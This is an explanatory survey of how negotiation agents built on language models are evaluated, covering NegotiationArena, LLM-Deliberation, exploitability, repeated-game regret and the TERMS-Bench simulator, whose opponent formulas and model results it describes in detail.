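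Two tit-for-tat players without a time limit might also negotiate forever, as Sierra, Faratin and Jennings point out in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*. They prove that two programs whose offers follow a time schedule always reach a deal if their acceptable ranges overlap and they have the same deadline.

Researchers still use programmed opponents because everyone who reruns the test faces the same ones. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models against a fixed roster of four programs, for 40 simulated days per model and role. Even with fixed opponents, the results depended on more than bargaining, because each call to a model had a 90-second limit and a model that failed after two retries forfeited the day. TERMS-Bench, a 2026 test, uses a more elaborate program that also sends messages in ordinary language.

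### Language models as opponents

A language model playing the opponent can respond to an argument or exploit a careless disclosure without anyone having written a rule for it. This makes the negotiation more realistic but the score harder to interpret, because a good result may come from the agent's skill or from the opponent's weakness. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TERMS-Bench, argues that results against another language model "confound agent competence with counterpart variability".

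An early example is *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024). Its platform, NegotiationArena, has three games: splitting $100, swapping two kinds of resource, and haggling over an object that costs the seller 40 to make and is worth 60 to the buyer. The paper tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, with 60 negotiations for each ordered pair. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average and so keeping 95% of the surplus. But one of the sellers, GPT-3.5, misread its instructions in 20% of its games as telling it to sell for exactly 40, so the buyer in those games needed no skill to get the whole surplus.

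A weak opponent can also make the agent do worse, as often happened in SOTOPIA. In one game about splitting $100, GPT-4 offered half. GPT-3.5 replied that both sides should put in $50, which was impossible because GPT-3.5 had no money. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but also raised its offer, first to $60 and then to $70.

GPT-4 was a fairly mechanical opponent. It tended to propose a price close to the midpoint of the last two proposals, and the final price rose with the opening price (a rank correlation of 0.72). An agent could do well against it simply by opening with an extreme price.

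Giving every agent the same opponent makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to that opponent. The opponent may also change. If researchers access a commercial model by its general name, the provider can replace the model behind that name, so agents tested in March and September may have negotiated with different opponents.

This matters because models can behave very differently under identical rules. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in a sealed-bid auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. One model did this in all 30 trials and the other in only one. Researchers can specify a dated version of a model, as Bianchi and colleagues did, though the provider may later withdraw it. An open-weight model is safer because anyone can keep a copy.

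### Begging and insults in NegotiationArena

Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether an agent can improve its payoff by changing its manner. GPT-4 played both sides, and the first player always had plain instructions. The second player had either plain instructions, orders to fake desperation and beg, or orders to be cunning and insult the other side. Each pairing played each game 80 times. Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by up to 20%.

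Insults carried more risk. In games about splitting $100, the insulting player won 82% of those that had a winner, while a second player with plain instructions almost never got more than half. Yet both averaged about $49, because players get nothing when they fail to reach a deal, and the win rate excludes those games.

These results are for a 2023 version of GPT-4 playing itself. Firmness on price still seems to help in newer models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that opening aggressively and then conceding in measured steps beat accommodating play in a round robin of five frontier models. This doesn't show that insults work.

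Newer buyers also differ in how well they handle a begging seller. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scored buyers facing such a seller on how much of the available surplus they captured. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored 0.42, and an untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.15. After training in price bargaining, the Qwen3 model scored 0.70, although it closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 (77% versus 89%). Measuring how much the begging itself lowered a buyer's score would require comparing it with the same buyer's score against a neutral seller. Both papers date from April 2026, and newer models have come out since.

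### Six parties, with a greedy player or a saboteur

With more than two parties, an opponent can also build a coalition. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a teaching exercise about a large construction project into a test known as LLM-Deliberation. Six parties, including the developer, a funder and environmentalists, negotiate over five issues with 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret points table and a minimum score. A deal passes if at least five parties, including the developer and the funder, reach their minimum. In the base game, 55 deals pass, so a random proposal would succeed 7.6% of the time. After 24 turns in total, the developer proposes the final deal.

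The researchers told some players to be greedy, maximising their own points while still aiming for a deal. A saboteur earned more from failed talks than from any deal, and was told to isolate one of the other parties. The table gives GPT-4's results when it played all six roles.

| Variant | Games ending in a deal that passes |
|---|---|
| Everyone willing to compromise | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
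| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |
| One greedy party that wants to restrict the project | 57% |
| Greedy developer | 27% |

With about 20 games per variant, only the drop to 27% is clearly larger than chance would produce. That drop is also the least surprising, since the developer writes the final proposal. A saboteur's assigned target did get a lower score in the final deal, particularly when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the developer and the funder. When the saboteur had no assigned target, the other parties often came together behind the majority position.

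A weak player could lower the success rate as much as a hostile one. When GPT-3.5 played the developer and GPT-4 played everyone else, success fell to 50%. Success also depended on the wording of the instructions. GPT-4's 81% success rate came from the best of six prompts, and with the other five it succeeded in 15% to 60% of games.

Later work casts doubt on how much negotiating the game requires. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the game with newer and mostly open models. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 80% of its ten games and Llama 3.3 70B in 70%. The researchers then removed the conversation, so that the agent playing the developer read the public description, reasoned alone for one or six steps, and named a final deal. In many scenarios, this worked about as well as negotiation among all six parties.

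One reason is that the other parties' preferences are easy to guess from their roles, as with the Environmental League. In the original study, GPT-4 correctly guessed 61% of the other parties' preferred options before anyone had spoken. The other parties also accept automatically if the final deal meets their minimum, so the developer has to find an acceptable deal but doesn't have to persuade anyone to take it. A high success rate in this game is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle adaptive opponents.

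Running language models as opponents also takes energy. García and colleagues estimate that one game with Llama 3.3 70B uses about 800 kilojoules, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours. This is little for one game, but a thousand games would use about 200 kilowatt-hours.

### Opponents with a memory, and people

The opponents described so far start every episode afresh. An opponent that learns across episodes may stop believing a bluff that worked the first time, so it can expose tactics that work only once. But each result then depends on the earlier episodes. A lucky or unlucky start can affect a whole series, so researchers need many separate series to average this out.

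Human opponents matter most if the agent is going to negotiate with people. They may lose patience, misunderstand an offer or care about fairness in ways that a simulated opponent doesn't reproduce. They are also slow and expensive to recruit, so samples tend to be as small as SOTOPIA's. Researchers also can't test two agents against the same person under identical conditions, because the person remembers the first negotiation.

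### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to an opponent is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. Exploitability measures how much an opponent can gain by playing a best response to the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is

(the opponent's payoff from its best response to the agent) − (the opponent's payoff when both sides play perfectly).

If the agent's exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better against it than against a perfect player.

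The definition needs some adjustment for negotiation, which isn't zero-sum. An opponent can always hold an agent to its BATNA, however skilled the agent is, by refusing every deal. A more informative worst case is the agent's payoff against an opponent that tries to maximise its own.

The buyer in the car sale captured 80% of the surplus from the yielding seller and 31% from the stubborn one, an average of 56%. The seller's best response to this buyer is to ask for 5,000 for nine rounds and sell for 4,000 in the tenth, which leaves the buyer with none of the surplus. The first two results don't show this weakness because neither seller was looking for it.

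Nobody can calculate a best response to a large language model in open conversation, so researchers train an opponent to find one. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained opponents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. They found that the model was too cooperative and that agents trained only for their own reward learned to exploit it.

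A simplified version of their splitting games shows how. Two players divide ten coins each round. A coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and they swap places every round. If the players claim more than ten coins in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. If both players leave the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points per round. If one of them starts claiming everything, its average rises to 52.5 and the other's falls to 25. If the other player responds by claiming everything too, both average 27.5, which is less than the 50 they got by cooperating. Piche and colleagues trained an agent to cooperate and to punish greed in this way. New agents trained against it failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

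A trained exploiter gives only a lower limit on an agent's exploitability, since a stronger exploiter might exist, but it is still useful for comparing versions of the agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against fixed versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against more advanced ones.

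Recent language models are exploitable even in very simple games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six of them in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. For each prompt, the opponent chose its move based on half of the model's replies and was tested against the other half. The opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff was 16% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 24% against GPT-6 Luna, 26% against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 56% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When the models had access to a randomiser, the largest gain was 14%. Matching pennies involves no bargaining, but a negotiating agent that bluffs in a recognisable pattern has the same weakness, which can go undetected for a long time if its opponents never look for the pattern.

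## TERMS-Bench: a programmed opponent whose hidden state the evaluator knows

When an agent negotiates against another language model, the result depends on the skill of both. Zhang and colleagues built TERMS-Bench in May 2026 to separate the two. The opponent is a program whose limit and temperament are known to the evaluator but hidden from the agent. Fixed formulas determine how it responds to the agent's offers, and a language model only puts its decisions into words. *PrefBench* (2026) has a similar design. A selling agent has five rounds to agree on a price with a simulated buyer whose valuation and bargaining traits are hidden.

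### The hidden type and the three kinds of episode

The agent plays the buyer or the seller of a single item and negotiates for up to ten rounds. It knows its own reservation price, and prices run from 0 to 100. On each turn, it sends a message and either names a price, accepts the opponent's last price, or ends the talks. It also reports its current beliefs about the opponent, and the opponent never sees this report.

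The opponent's hidden type has three parts:

- its limit r, the reservation price
- its urgency κ, a number from 0 to 1
- its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

Neither side gets anything without a deal.

Zhang and colleagues divide the episodes into three regimes. In the overlap regime, the simulator draws a midpoint and a width for the ZOPA. For example, with a midpoint of 60 and a width of 25, about the median, the buyer's limit is 72.5 and the seller's is 47.5. The urgency-shift regime keeps the same limits but makes the opponent more urgent. In the no-deal regime, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so there is no ZOPA.

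The simulator randomises the opponent's opening price. If the opponent always opened at the same distance from its limit, an agent could work out the limit from the first price. A neutral seller with a limit of 60 and an urgency of 0.5 opens anywhere from about 67 to 87, plus a little noise.

### How the opponent accepts, walks out and concedes

The program never accepts a price beyond its limit. For any other offer, it calculates a score and accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where

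score = 6d + κ − 2(1 − √(k/K)) + ρ × speed + ξ × rigidity.

Here d is how much better the offer is for the opponent than its limit, as a fraction of the price range, and k is the current round out of K = 10. The opponent is therefore more likely to accept when the price is good, its need for a deal is urgent, and the deadline is close. "Speed" is the agent's average recent concession, as a fraction of the price range. "Rigidity" is 1 if the agent's last concession was smaller than 10% of the range, and 0 otherwise. The weights ρ and ξ depend on the stance.

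Suppose a buyer keeps bidding 70 to a seller with a limit of 60 and an urgency of 0.5. In round 4, the first three terms add up to 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.735 = 0.365. In the mildest version of the program, the rigidity term is 0.4 if the seller is conciliatory, 0 if it is neutral and −0.5 if it is aggressive. The seller then accepts with a probability of 68%, 59% or 47%, respectively, so holding firm works best against a conciliatory opponent.

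From round 5, the program may also walk out, but only if the agent's latest offer is beyond the program's limit. In round 5, the probability that the program walks out is 18% for a bid 10 points short of that limit and 82% for a bid 20 points short.

If it neither accepts nor leaves, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − r) + noise.

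If a seller with a limit of 60 last asked 100 and concedes a quarter of the distance to its limit each turn (λ = 0.25), its next price is 100 − 0.25 × 40 = 90. The remaining distance is then 30, so the following price is 90 − 0.25 × 30 = 82.5. The steps shrink as the price approaches the limit. The program also prevents noise from pushing the price past the limit or back up.

The fraction λ isn't constant:

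λ = 0.12 + 0.28κ − c × (agent's average recent concession) + stance adjustment.

The adjustment is +0.10 for a conciliatory opponent and −0.10 for an aggressive one, and the program sets λ to zero if it comes out negative. The weight c is always positive, so the opponent yields less when the agent yields more, which is the reverse of tit-for-tat. This is meant to punish an eager agent, because a buyer that keeps raising its bid gives the seller a reason to wait.

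The next table shows the price a seller asks after asking 100, given a limit of 60, an urgency of 0.5 and no noise. "Mild" and "hardball" are the lowest and highest settings of c.

| Seller | Buyer has held still | Buyer has been raising its bid by 10 a round |
|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory, mild | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Neutral, mild | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Aggressive, mild | 93.6 | 97.6 |
| Aggressive, hardball | 93.6 | 100 |

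Against an aggressive opponent, neither conceding quickly nor holding still works well. In the earlier example, the mild aggressive seller has a 57% chance of accepting the bid of 70 if the buyer has been raising its bids by 10 a round, compared with 47% if the buyer has held still. But the same concessions almost stop the seller from lowering its own price. The best pace of concession depends on the opponent's stance, so an agent should gain from working out that stance.

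### Six families of opponent

Zhang and colleagues vary the settings to create six families of opponent. The agent doesn't know which one it faces.

| Family | What mainly drives its prices | What its wording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its hidden type | Its stance, fairly reliably |
| Taciturn | Its hidden type | Nothing |
| Expressive | The agent's recent moves | Its stance, fairly reliably |
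| Strategic | The agent's recent moves | Nothing |
| Stochastic | A mixture, with a lot of noise | Its stance, weakly |
| Adversarial | The agent's recent moves, with hardball settings | Constant pressure, whatever the stance |

In the adversarial family, 80% of opponents are aggressive. In the others, the three stances are equally likely.

Once the program has fixed its action and price, it draws a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing), and GPT-5.2 writes one to three sentences to match. GPT-5.2 has to repeat the price exactly and can't introduce new facts or deadlines. In the candid and expressive families, the tone is positive in about 75% of a conciliatory opponent's messages, 25% of a neutral one's and 2% of an aggressive one's, so an attentive agent can learn something from the tone about which kind of opponent it faces.

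Candid and taciturn opponents follow the same price rules and differ only in their wording. The same is true of expressive and strategic opponents. Comparing the two families in each pair should therefore show whether an agent uses the opponent's wording.

### Deal rate and surplus

A program calculates all the scores from the record of each episode, so there is no judge model.

| Metric | What it measures |
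|---|---|
| Surplus efficiency | Average surplus share over all episodes where a deal was possible, counting failed talks as zero |
| Agreement rate | Share of those episodes that ended in a deal |
| Surplus given agreement | Average surplus share over the deals alone |
| False agreement rate | Share of no-deal episodes that ended in a deal anyway |
| Belief error | Average error in the agent's estimates of the opponent's limit, urgency and stance |
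| Critical violations | Share of episodes with an illegal move or a price worse than the agent's own limit |

The first three are linked. If a deal was possible in N episodes and the agent closed A of them, then

surplus efficiency = (sum of surplus shares) / N = (A / N) × (sum of surplus shares / A),

which is the agreement rate times the surplus given agreement. GPT-4o mini closed 52.2% of the possible deals and captured 36.3% of the surplus in those, so its surplus efficiency was 0.522 × 0.363 = 0.189.

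The choice between these metrics can change the ranking. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a later test in which agents run an online business, ranks negotiation by surplus given agreement and reports the agreement rate separately. This ranking doesn't penalise failed talks, and the agents that captured the most per deal sometimes held out until the talks collapsed.

### Results for 13 models

Thirteen models each played 1,800 episodes, 100 for every combination of regime and family. All of them faced the same draws of limits, types and opening prices, and played buyer and seller equally often. Models that could reason before answering did so at the highest available setting. For comparison, the researchers ran three simple rules, which concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The next table shows results from May 2026 for seven of the models and two of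 the rules. Newer versions of most of the models have come out since.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus given agreement | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
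| Fixed 30% concession | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Fixed 1% concession | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Every model except GPT-4o mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the agreement rate hardly separates them. It is also misleading, because an agent can raise it by accepting worse deals. Doubao and the fixed 30% rule tie for the highest agreement rate, but Doubao ranks twelfth of the thirteen models on surplus, and the 30% rule captured less surplus than every model except GPT-4o mini.

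Negotiating for longer explains part of the difference in surplus. When selling and making the first offer, Doubao ended negotiations after 2.1 rounds on average, compared with 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.0 for GLM-5.1. But refusing to concede isn't enough for a high surplus. The 1% rule barely conceded, and almost all its deals came from accepting the opponent's price.

An agent's better result against an urgent opponent doesn't prove that the agent detected the urgency, because an urgent opponent concedes faster to everyone. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 0.670 in the overlap regime and 0.738 in the urgency-shift regime, a gain of 0.068. The 1% rule, which can't detect urgency, still gained about 0.034.

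All the models did worse in harder episodes, such as those with a narrow ZOPA or an aggressive opponent. From the easiest fifth to the hardest, surplus efficiency fell by between 27% and 58%. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first overall, dropped from 0.78 to 0.45 and ranked fifth in the hardest group, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was best.

Anyone who knows both limits can also check an interpretation of a transcript. In one episode, GPT-5.4, as the seller, came down from 55 to 34.9 and then accepted the buyer's price of 29.72. The seller's limit was 17.8 and the buyer's was 29.7, so by Zhang and colleagues' formula the seller captured the entire surplus. However, they put its share at about zero and use the episode to illustrate an overly accommodating style.

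### When no deal is possible

No-deal episodes are the only ones in which accepting is plainly wrong, so they are needed to detect an agent that accepts every offer. Of the 13 models in TERMS-Bench, only Qwen3.6-Plus closed an impossible deal, in one of its 600 no-deal episodes.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the opponent never accepts a price beyond its own limit. An agent can fail only by agreeing to a price beyond its own limit, which the instructions explicitly forbid. The agents' behavior before the talks ended is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 ended the talks itself in only 6% of the no-deal episodes and GPT-5.5 in 12%. In nearly all the others, the opponent walked out first. These agents might have wasted a lot of time against an opponent that kept talking.

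GPT-4o mini ended the talks in every no-deal episode, but it also failed to close nearly half of the possible deals. In one of those, it was a seller that could accept as little as 30.9, and the buyer would have paid up to 51.6. It asked for 90, received one counter-offer and left. An agent that always walks away would score perfectly on no-deal episodes, so this score means little without the agreement rate.

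Some agents also proposed or accepted prices worse than their own limits: Qwen3.6-Plus in 37 episodes, Grok 4.20 in 27 and GLM-5.1 in 24. According to the published breakdown, all of these episodes were in the no-deal regime, where the opponent never offers a price the agent can accept and the agent is under pressure to keep conceding. Only one ended in a deal, but a less scrupulous opponent could have exploited the others.

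### Informative wording and lower surplus

All 13 models captured less surplus from opponents whose wording revealed their stance than from opponents whose wording revealed nothing. The difference ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and was statistically distinguishable from zero for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to agents conceding too much to a friendly opponent and reacting badly to a pushy one.

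Part of the penalty may instead come from the draw of episodes. Each family has its own random draw of stances, urgencies and opening prices, and all the models face the same draw. If the candid and expressive opponents happened to be slightly tougher, every model would show a penalty. The fixed rules provide a check because they ignore wording. In the published scores for each family, the 10% rule also captured 0.039 less from the opponents with informative wording, and the 1% rule captured about 0.03 less. The 30% rule showed almost no difference. The median penalty among the models was 0.044, so the wording may account for only a small part of it.

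Running an agent against the same hidden types with and without messages gives better evidence. GPT-5 captured 0.522 when it could read the opponent's messages and 0.558 when it saw only the prices. When the researchers gave it extra information about the opponent, it still did better without messages, by 0.02 to 0.04. For GPT-4o mini, the messages made almost no difference (0.210 with them and 0.201 without). In a separate test with fewer episodes, removing the messages raised the surplus given agreement by 0.040 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Reading the messages therefore seems to lower some strong models' results slightly, though probably by less than the comparison between families suggests.

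### Beliefs that did not improve

For every leading model, the average error in its estimates of the opponent stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, although seeing more of the opponent's prices should have improved them. This may partly be a selection effect, because easy negotiations end early and leave only the difficult ones in the later rounds.

The estimates of stance were especially poor. Zhang and colleagues score them with a Brier score, which measures the squared error of the stated probabilities, so lower is better. On their scale, an agent that always gave each stance a probability of one third would score 0.333. The models in the full breakdown scored between 0.324 and 0.364, about the same as that agent would. Their estimates of the opponent's limit were off by 11 to 13 points on average, about half the width of a typical ZOPA, except for GPT-4o mini's, which were off by 22.

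More accurate beliefs didn't reliably lead to better deals either, which is another case of the knowing-doing gap. Grok 4.20 had the lowest overall belief error but ranked ninth on surplus.

### Splitting the gap to the reference policy

Because Zhang and colleagues know the simulator's rules exactly, they can calculate a near-optimal way to play against it. They start from the last round and find the best action for each possible belief about the opponent, then work back one round at a time, taking the later choices as given. This reference policy uses all the simulator's formulas and receives the tone and posture labels directly, while an agent has to infer them from the messages. The best models earned about 77% as much as the reference policy.

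To find out where the rest goes, the researchers had agents play the same kinds of episode with different information:

- With normal information, the agent has to infer the hidden type itself.
- With ideal beliefs, it receives a summary of the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's limit, urgency and stance.
- With the type revealed, it learns the actual limit, urgency and stance.

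The gap to the reference policy then splits into three parts, where U is the average payoff:

U(reference) − U(normal) = [U(ideal beliefs) − U(normal)] + [U(type revealed) − U(ideal beliefs)] + [U(reference) − U(type revealed)].

Zhang and colleagues call these parts inference, uncertainty and control. Inference is the gain from replacing the agent's beliefs with better ones. Uncertainty is the further gain from removing all doubt about the opponent's type. Control is the loss that remains when the agent knows everything about the opponent. The next table gives each part as a percentage of the gap. The uncertainty figure for GPT-4o mini and the control figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 are calculated from each model's other two percentages.

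| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o mini gained almost nothing from being given the opponent's type, so its problem was using the information. The stronger models used the type well, but ideal beliefs helped them much less. They may have been unable to turn a list of probabilities into a better price, or the probabilities may have left too much doubt about the limit to be useful. The stance scores make it unlikely that the models' own beliefs were already good enough to explain the smaller gain.

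The control figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is negative, which means that it beat the reference policy once it knew the type. This is possible because the reference policy, as Zhang and colleagues define it, still has to infer the type. The agent's information advantage can therefore offset its mistakes in the control figure, so a figure near zero doesn't prove that the agent made none.

To find out which information matters, the researchers also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini progressively more of the opponent's hidden state. The table shows each model's surplus efficiency against opponents that sent no messages.

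| What the agent knew | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The opponent's formulas | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| Also its family | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its limit | 0.967 | 0.182 |

Knowing the seller's limit helped GPT-5 about four times as much as everything else combined. The acceptance rule explains why. A neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 has a 30% chance of accepting a bid exactly at its limit in round 1 and a 44% chance in round 4, and it never walks out over such a bid. A buyer that knows the limit can therefore keep repeating that price and will nearly always get it. Much of the gap between a strong model and a perfect score comes from not knowing the limit, which the simulator deliberately makes hard to infer.

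Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to repeatedly test and rewrite the prompt for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. On 1,800 new episodes, the average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the distance to a reference with full information. An agent also gets full marks under this score for leaving a no-deal episode without a deal. The final prompt recommended an ambitious opening price and small, shrinking concessions. With it, the agent closed fewer deals but got more from each. A model's rank in TERMS-Bench could therefore partly reflect how well the standard prompt suits it.

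### Amazon prices

To test whether the ranking depends on the artificial 0-to-100 price scale, Zhang and colleagues built a second version from the price histories of 831 Amazon products in 14 categories. The agent sees the product's description and its average, lowest and highest past prices. Both sides' limits lie around the average price.

The typical ZOPA is about $29 wide, but the median range of allowed prices is now $1,694. The zone covers 1.3% of the range, compared with 24.6% in the original version. An agent has to use the product's usual price as a guide, because it would rarely find the zone by trying prices across the whole range.

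Eleven of the 13 models were tested on this version, and their ranking was close to the original (rank correlation 0.90). Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first and GPT-4o mini stayed last. The differences between models grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.639 to 0.671, while Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 0.604 to 0.492 and Kimi K2.6 from 0.597 to 0.498. No model closed an impossible deal.

The correlation shows that the ranking holds when prices change and some product information is added, but not that it would hold against a different opponent, because both versions use the same program. In one respect, the Amazon version is a weaker test of bargaining. The formulas measure offers and concessions as fractions of the allowed range, so a difference of $29 has little effect. In round 4, a neutral opponent with an urgency of 0.5 accepts a price at its own limit with a probability of 44%. If the agent instead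 gives away the whole surplus, the probability rises only to about 46%, compared with 78% for a typical ZOPA in the original version. For the same reason, the opponent hardly reacts to concessions of this size, so pacing them matters less than in the original version and finding the right price region matters more.

### What the program cannot test

The parties negotiate over one price, so the test measures value claiming but not value creation.

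The agent can write a convincing argument, a bluff or an insult, but only its prices enter the opponent's formulas for accepting, conceding and walking out. The test can therefore measure whether the opponent's language influences the agent, but not whether the agent can influence anyone through language.

The opponent's formulas draw on research about human bargaining, but Zhang and colleagues didn't fit them to data from people. They chose to make the opponent punish concessions, but some people respond to a concession with one of their own. The reference policy is optimal only for this simulator's formulas and mix of opponents, so an agent that scores 77% isn't necessarily 77% as good as the best possible negotiator. Because the rules are fixed, an agent can also score well by learning how the program behaves.

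The program never learns, even when it meets the same agent many times. In an extension of the test, an agent starts with $100 and buys from a pool of five suppliers over 50 periods, paying about $11 a period in running costs. It meets each supplier about ten times and can keep notes to use in later meetings. Each supplier applies the same formulas at the tenth meeting as at the first, however often the agent has bluffed. Five of the seven models tested finished with $380 to $443 on average, while GPT-4o mini finished with $21 and went bankrupt in two of its four sessions. With four sessions per model, the order among the top five is uncertain.

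## Opponents that learn over repeated negotiations

When the same two parties negotiate repeatedly, each can learn the other's habits. The suppliers in TERMS-Bench never do this. Both parties also have a reason to keep their promises, because one that gains from a trick in one negotiation may do worse in the next as a result.

### A predictable buyer

Suppose the agent is the buyer in the earlier car sale and repeats it ten times with the same seller. The agent will pay at most 4,000, and the seller will accept no less than 3,000. The agent always opens at 3,200, then offers the midpoint between its opening and the seller's asking price, as long as the midpoint is below 4,000. The seller notices this and raises its asking price.

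| Episode | Seller asks | Price | Agent's gain | Gain with an opening of 2,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 3,500 | 500 | 800 |
| 2 | 4,200 | 3,700 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 to 10 (each) | 4,600 | 3,900 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | | | 1,600 | 4,600 |

The agent's share of the surplus falls from 50% to 10%, although it negotiates exactly the same way each time. A single-episode test would have recorded the 50%.

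Regret is a standard measure of how much an agent loses by failing to adapt:

regret = (total from the best single strategy against the opponent's recorded moves) − (agent's actual total).

If the agent's only choices were to open at 3,200 or 2,600 every time, its regret would be 4,600 − 1,600 = 3,000, or 300 per episode. If an agent learns well, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found this pattern when language models played many simple repeated games.

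However, the last column of the table assumes that the seller would have asked the same prices whatever the agent did. A seller that had learned to expect an opening of 2,600 would ask 5,200, and the price would again be 3,900. If the agent keeps splitting the difference, lowering the opening helps only until the seller learns to expect it.

This version of the measure, called external regret, can also make a good strategy look bad. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who minimise external regret end up exploiting each other and earn 0.2 per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6, yet their external regret is high. The calculation assumes the other player would have kept cooperating and leaves out retaliation,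 so exploitation looks more profitable in every round.

Their alternative measure accounts for how the opponent would have responded to different play. They show that no agent can keep this kind of regret low against every possible opponent. For example, a seller might permanently refuse to deal with a buyer whose first bid was too low, and the buyer couldn't know this before bidding. Their guarantees therefore require limits on how strongly the past affects play.

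### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is a learning rule from 1951. After each episode, a player counts how often the opponent has made each choice, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next episode, and picks its best response to them.

Suppose a seller has held firm in six of ten car sales and given way in four. The buyer is choosing between two final bids. A bid of 3,100 would gain the buyer 900, but the seller accepts it only when giving way. A bid of 3,500 would gain 500, and the seller accepts it in either case. Based on the seller's record, the low bid has an expected gain of 0.4 × 900 = 360, so the buyer bids 3,500. If the seller then gives way six times in a row, the record becomes ten out of sixteen. The low bid's expected gain rises to 0.625 × 900 = 562.5, and the buyer switches to it.

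A buyer that always picks the move with the highest expected gain is predictable. Smooth fictitious play adds a small random amount to each move's estimated gain before choosing, which makes the buyer's next move harder to guess.

### Simulating the opponent before each move

In free conversation there is nothing to count, because an opponent hardly ever repeats a message exactly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, replace the counting with a language model that imitates the opponent. They don't change any model's weights. At each turn, the method works as follows:

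1. The agent has the full transcript of every past episode and a list of past prices and rewards. Its prompt tells it to summarise these and reflect on them.
2. It proposes five strategies, such as a fair split or tit-for-tat, and writes a candidate message for each.
3. A second model reads the transcripts, describes how the opponent tends to behave, and then plays the opponent. For each candidate, this model and the ordinary agent play out the rest of the episode.
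4. The agent sends the message with the highest simulated reward.

The method was tested on a sale in which the item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63. Suppose four of a buyer's simulated episodes end at prices of 55, 52, 50 and 54, and the fifth ends without a deal. The buyer's gains are 8, 11, 13, 9 and 0, so it sends the third message.

When the imitating model cannot confidently predict the opponent's reply, it is instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent. This encourages the agent to try new moves. If the real opponent reacts badly, that reaction is added to the record for the next simulation.

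### The case against a fixed strategy

Systems such as AlphaGo train against themselves to find a strategy that does well even against the strongest opponent. Liu and colleagues argue that such a strategy can be too cautious in negotiation, where much of the gain comes from adjusting to a particular partner. A seller that prepares for a perfect bargainer may accept 3,500 from a buyer who would have paid 3,900.

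They also prove that no fixed strategy is best against every opponent. In the proof, the opponent accepts a deal only after hearing the message the agent is least likely to send. With 1,000 possible messages, the agent earns at most a thousandth of what it could have earned by knowing the right one.

The proof is correct but matters little in practice, because nobody negotiates like this and a learning agent would need a very long time to find the right message. The experiments are more relevant. They paired seven styles of play, including rational, fair, emotional, cunning and desperate, and no style was best against all the others.

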